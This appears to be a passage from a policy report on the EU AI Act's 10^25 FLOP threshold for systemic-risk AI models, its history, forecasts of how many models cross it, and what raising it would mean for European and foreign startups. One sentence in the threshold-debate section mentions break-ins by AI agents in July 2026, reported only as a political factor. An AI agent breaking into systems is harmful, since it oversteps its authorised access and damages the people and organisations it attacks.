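Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX image models, is probably far below the threshold too. Epoch AI found no image model above 10^25 FLOP as of mid-2025. It compared leading systems with Stable Diffusion 3, whose developer reported using less than 10^23 FLOP, under a hundredth of the threshold. Video models need much more compute. Meta's Movie Gen was slightly below 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 were above it. An image company that moves into video could therefore approach the threshold much faster than one would expect from its earlier models.

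Aleph Alpha in Germany and Domyn in Italy train language models for businesses and governments, and both have published a summary for a recent model. AIAL gave Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, and Domyn Large a B+ on both. These grades concern training data, and neither model has a public compute estimate. Both models are probably below the threshold, because neither company was on Epoch's list in 2025 and a training run that reaches the threshold takes thousands of chips for weeks. However, this is weak evidence about models from 2026.

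Poolside, which builds coding models and operates in Europe and the United States, is the hardest to classify. It has not signed the Code or appeared on Epoch's list, and AIAL includes none of its models, even among those with missing summaries. Coding models often rely on a lot of reinforcement learning, so counting only pre-training compute could greatly understate the total.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Training summary | Position relative to 10^25 FLOP |
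|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | For some models | Large 2 and Large 4 probably above |
| Aleph Alpha | Yes | Kolibri-1 | Probably below; no compute figure |
| Domyn | Yes | Domyn Large | Probably below; no compute figure |
| Black Forest Labs | Yes | FLUX.3; missing for four versions of FLUX.2 | Probably far below |
| Pleias | Yes | Yes | Far below |
| Poolside | No | None listed | Unknown |

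A company can also come close to the threshold by building on someone else's model. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two open models on Epoch's list, were trained with 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A European startup that trains either one further would reach the one-third limit at 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Nemotron and 1.3 × 10^25 for Llama. Few startups would spend that much on a modification when they could train a newer design from scratch for a similar price.

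### Which small companies signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full Code. About half are small or medium-sized developers. Besides the five European companies in the table, they include the Dutch company Dweve, the French software firm LINAGORA, Almawave from Italy, Bria AI from Israel, Cohere from Canada and WRITER from the United States, as well as AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

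An older copy of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight of them are no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission does not explain why on its page, but some of these companies may have found that they were never providers of a GPAI model.

Most small signatories have no model in the systemic-risk tier, so the safety chapter has no practical effect for them. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* lists proportionate obligations and transparency towards customers and authorities among the company's reasons for signing the Code. The company had helped shape the Code at the AI Office's invitation, so it was hardly a neutral judge of it.

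AIAL could not find training-data summaries for WRITER's Palmyra X5 and X6, three Almawave models or several of Cohere's models, although all three companies signed the Code of Practice. These findings are preliminary, and AIAL admits that summaries can be hard to locate, but they suggest that small signatories have more immediate problems with Article 53 than with systemic risk.

### Startups outside the EU

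Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* confirms that a startup in Toronto or San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris if it places a model on the EU market. The duties may apply even if the startup has no European customers of its own, because a model also reaches the market as part of a chatbot or app (Mayer Brown, 2025), and another company may sell that product in the EU.

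Non-European startups have already reached the threshold. The American startup Inflection AI reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates 1.2 × 10^25 for GLM-4, from the Chinese startup Zhipu. If either company released such a model in the EU today, it would have to determine whether the model exceeded the threshold.

Some startups comply without signing the Code. Thinking Machines, an American startup, has not signed it but has published summaries for its Inkling and Inkling Small models. AIAL gave both a C+ on each measure, slightly better than Mistral's grades.

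## Should the 10^25 threshold be raised?

When EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, it was about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Leading models now use around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As a result, a threshold chosen for frontier models increasingly covers mid-range models such as Mistral's. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and experts and governments have urged it to, but it has not.

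### How negotiators arrived at the number

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In 2023, the European Parliament added binding duties for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for what the Act calls GPAI models. Negotiators then discussed a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

Mistral led the opposition to this, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties on*. The company was seven months old that December and had 22 staff, but investors valued it at about $2 billion. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that Mistral had opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, in charge of EU relations. In Germany, the government championed Aleph Alpha, whose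 investors included SAP and Bosch.

On 9 November, representatives of several member states spoke out against any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal mainly to Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their national AI companies. In a joint paper that Table.Media obtained that month, the three countries opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The law would still have covered high-risk products built on the models. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that it could have reached the ChatGPT app but not the GPT-4 model underneath.

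Parliament rejected this. Axel Voss, one of its German members, argued that even self-regulation would need minimum standards on transparency, cybersecurity and information. Spain, then chairing the Council, proposed a compromise, but it also failed to win over the three countries, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The Commission then offered a text that avoided the term "foundation models" and required developers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. After a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, negotiators provisionally agreed on a similar text, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*.

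The result was the present system of light duties for every provider and heavier ones above a compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) considers the three countries' campaign largely successful, because the Act left out most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed. But the countries did not get self-regulation, since the Act has binding rules and fines for both tiers.

The Act does not explain how legislators chose 10^25. An American executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold of 10^26, ten times higher. Erben and colleagues infer that EU legislators wanted to capture the most advanced models of the time. A few days after the deal, Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, were thought to exceed the EU threshold. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission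 told journalists 10^25 was just an "initial threshold".

Mistral may have slightly exceeded the 10^25 FLOP threshold almost immediately, with Mistral Large, which it released in February 2024. It announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. This weakened the argument that Europe needed looser rules to build an independent alternative to American companies.

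### The July 2025 call for a pause

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and GPAI models. Mistral had more at stake in the GPAI pause than most of the signatories. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named it alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as a developer whose models the rules would cover from August.

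The Commission refused, and the GPAI duties began on schedule. The companies later got part of what they wanted, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. But a pause would only have delayed the systemic-risk duties. Permanently exempting a company like Mistral from them would require a higher threshold or a successful rebuttal.

### How many models exceed the threshold

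Epoch AI's list of 33 models, from mid-2025, is the most recent detailed count. Epoch AI looked for candidates among the recent releases of developers with enough chips, the top scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It could not rule out another 22 models, though they were probably below the threshold.

The 33 models come from only 12 developers, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. Epoch AI estimates the compute for 25 of the models. Just two of these, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded the other 23, including GPT-4.

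Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the number will grow. Their study, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), works in three steps:

1. It projects the total compute that developers will use for AI. The central assumption is growth of 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4 times) and the historical trend (6.3 times).
2. It assumes that 40% of this compute goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
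3. It divides the training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90%.

The researchers then fill each size class with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out. They repeat this 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the share of training compute that goes to the largest model. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results:

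| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The actual count fits the forecast so far. The median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, when Epoch AI had found 33. This is a weak test, though, because Kumar and Manning built their model with Epoch's data and already knew of 30 such models when they published in April 2025. They also checked that the method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data that included those years. Without a newer count, nobody can say whether the forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 is about right.

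Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects how much developers will invest in that run, how much computing power this will buy and how long the run will last. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and assumes their training compute will be distributed below the largest run's as it has been in the past. It projects about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from about 60, if investment stalls, to more than 500, if AI proves very profitable and many companies compete at the frontier.

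These figures are higher than Kumar and Manning's, whose median for the end of 2027 is 47. But both studies find that any fixed threshold catches more new models each year than the year before. Erben and colleagues' projection is uncertain, with confidence intervals for dates up to August 2026 that run from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

These figures are not forecasts of how many models will be in the EU's systemic-risk tier. They include models that developers may never offer in Europe and video models that may not count as general-purpose, and they leave out models that enter the tier because another company modified them. They also count models rather than companies, so if today's dozen developers release most of the new models, the Commission will have far more models to supervise but not many more companies.

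### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become cheaper and more common.

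Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts the act. It also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. They can block the act but not rewrite it. If the Commission published a draft in January 2027 and adopted the act in March, the new threshold could apply by June, or by September if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

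The earlier date would matter to Mistral because it has until 2 August 2027 to bring Large 2 into compliance. Raising the threshold to 10^26 in June would free the model from the systemic-risk duties before they applied. Mistral cannot count on this, so it still has to prepare.

### The debate since 2025

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter, also supported a revision, but because they wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the most dangerous models. They also wanted a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

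The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which helps explain why the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold.

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published a study by Erben and colleagues that recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the threshold should capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become.

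*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities in February 2026 but had not committed to an update by April, even though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. Enforcement began that August with the threshold unchanged, and the Commission had not announced a new one by early December. The break-ins by AI agents in July may have made it politically harder to relax any rule on powerful models.

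### What each option would mean for startups

The table applies the main proposals to companies and invented examples from earlier sections:

| Option | Startups it would release | Startups it would keep or add | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Mistral, on current estimates; the Ghent and Tallinn startups | Only those that can pay for a frontier-scale run | Commission, by delegated act |
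| Tie it to a tenth of the largest known run | The same ones today, and more as the frontier moves | Those close to the frontier | Commission, though a formula may need a change to the Act |
| Use capability tests | Ghent, if its forecast proves right | A small distilled model with strong hacking skills; possibly Mistral Large 4 | Commission for added benchmarks; legislators to drop compute entirely |
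| Make rebuttal easier | Ghent, and Mistral for Large 2, once the Commission agrees | Those with a model near the frontier | Commission for its Guidelines; legislators for a binding deadline |

**A threshold of 10^26** would take every Mistral model with a public compute estimate out of the systemic-risk rules. Mistral would also gain the open-source exemption for Large 4 if the model's licence qualifies. Startups that modify a systemic-risk model without knowing its training compute would benefit too, because their limit is tied to the threshold and should rise with it.

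Raising the threshold to 10^26 might help Mistral only briefly. At 35% utilisation and in a 16-bit format, the 13,800 GPUs that it borrowed money to buy in March 2026 would perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days. A startup with several hundred million euros could also afford such a run. In 2024, Clark estimated the computing cost at $104 million, including an allowance for failures, and chips have become more efficient since.

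**A moving threshold** would avoid repeated amendments. Erben and colleagues give the example of setting it one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, which would put it at 10^26 today, with the frontier at 10^27. If frontier compute keeps growing four- to fivefold each year, the threshold would reach around 2 × 10^27 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028. That is close to the earlier rough estimate that the AI Office's evaluation unit could test about 16 models a year.

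Erben and colleagues see several problems with this option, including that developers could not be sure where the threshold would be when they finished a model, and that a leading laboratory could influence it by choosing what to disclose. The uncertainty should do startups little harm, because the largest run normally gets larger and the threshold would usually rise with it. Disclosure is a bigger problem, because the Commission receives compute figures in notifications, but a threshold based on confidential figures would be hard for anyone else to check.

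**Capability tests** would measure what the law is meant to address. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by the Canadian language-model developer Cohere, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises one-dimensional compute thresholds for departing from the original Act's technological neutrality.

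Tests can be run only after training, and they go out of date quickly. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that providers cannot yet rely on benchmarks alone for legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores on existing benchmarks and developers keep replacing those benchmarks. It proposes keeping compute as an imperfect measure for now and adding a capability-based alternative. A startup might then calculate its compute before training and use test results afterwards to leave the systemic-risk tier.

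**Easier rebuttal** would come close to that without a new threshold. The Commission could drop the word "manifestly" from its Guidelines, say which models it will use for comparison and promise an answer within, for example, eight weeks. The Ghent startup would then probably know its status before its model crossed the threshold. But every startup above 10^25 FLOP would still have to prepare a case, and the AI Office would have to decide dozens of them. Rebuttal works best when there are few exceptions, but the forecasts suggest that most models above 10^25 FLOP will soon be well behind the frontier.

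### The case for a higher threshold

Training compute has grown so much that even a threshold of 10^26 would be relatively strict by the standards of 2023. The largest model at the time of the deal, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Today's largest model used 10^27 FLOP, so the same ratio would put the threshold at 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* makes the general point that a threshold has to rise if it is meant to stay focused on the most capable models. The European Commission also says the purpose of updating the threshold is to keep singling out the most advanced models.

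Defenders of the current threshold can reply that a model does not become harmless when better ones appear, but this is an objection to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Commission has to apply.

Cheaper computing strengthens the argument about costs. On the earlier estimates for a 40-person startup, one year of staff for the systemic-risk duties would add roughly 5% to 25% to the computing cost of a 10^25 run. The same team would add at most about 2.5% to the cost of a run ten times larger. As computing gets cheaper, these percentages rise, which affects companies just above the threshold but matters little to a frontier laboratory.

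The same argument has come up in American politics. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to require technical tests of frontier models, as it does for aircraft. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would. Sacks has long opposed strict AI rules, but his point about fixed costs is still valid.

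Supporters of the present threshold answer that the Code already scales some of the work to a model's risk. This argument is weak for a startup's first model, because the most valuable concessions require a reference model, which the startup will rarely have. Supporters also argue that a company able to spend millions on training can afford to test the result. This argument is stronger, because a startup that cannot afford to check whether its model helps people build weapons should perhaps not release it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

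The AI Office's limited capacity is another reason to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 40 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027, and 23 will pass 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the problem but not solve it, because 23 models would still exceed the unit's capacity of roughly 16. The Office can also choose which models to examine, as it does now, but this doesn't reduce the work for startups, which have the same duties whether or not they are examined.

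### The case for keeping 10^25

The main technical argument against raising the threshold is that algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI cites estimates that these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, or about 6 to 150 over three years. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can therefore do things that would have needed at least 6 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, which was more than any model had used by then.

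Followed through, however, this argument would require a much lower threshold. To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to between 6.7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the lower figure, which is below the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, nearly every startup that trains its own language model would be in the systemic-risk tier. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. They expect frontier compute to keep growing faster than algorithms improve, although they stress that measurements of algorithmic progress at that scale are poor.

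Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues write that regulators can use it either to learn early what the newest models can do or to cover every model that has reached a certain level of ability. The first purpose favours raising the threshold over time and the second favours lowering it, so a fixed number would not serve either for long.

A more serious concern about raising the threshold is that smaller models can have dangerous skills. A 2023 Verfassungsblog article pointed out that developers were already making smaller models more powerful, and gave Mistral's latest model at the time as an example. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude Mistral Large 4 from the systemic-risk tier, although it does well on several hacking tests.

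The Commission can individually designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, which suggests combining it with other evidence. But designation leaves the Commission to identify these models, and it may first hear of one when the model is already on sale or its weights are public. The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that the Commission hears from more providers before release than it would under a higher threshold.

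Legal certainty is one reason to keep the current threshold. Startups can plan around a fixed number, and if it rose, companies that have already hired safety staff would see competitors avoid the same expense. But raising the threshold only removes duties, so it cannot impose new ones on a startup in the middle of a training run. The present uncertainty may be worse than an increase, because companies have known since 2025 that the number might change but not when or by how much. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds so that developers can plan their next models.

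On balance, 10^26 FLOP fits the Act's definition of systemic risk better than 10^25 does, but only if the Commission is ready to find and designate dangerous models below 10^26. Legislators could reduce the risk of missing such models by still requiring providers to notify the Commission at 10^25 and send basic test results before release, while starting the full Article 55 duties at 10^26. A startup whose model fell between the two thresholds would then need a few weeks of work instead of a permanent safety team, and the AI Office would still learn about the model in time. The Commission could not make this change by delegated act, because Article 52 ties notification to the same condition as the systemic-risk duties.
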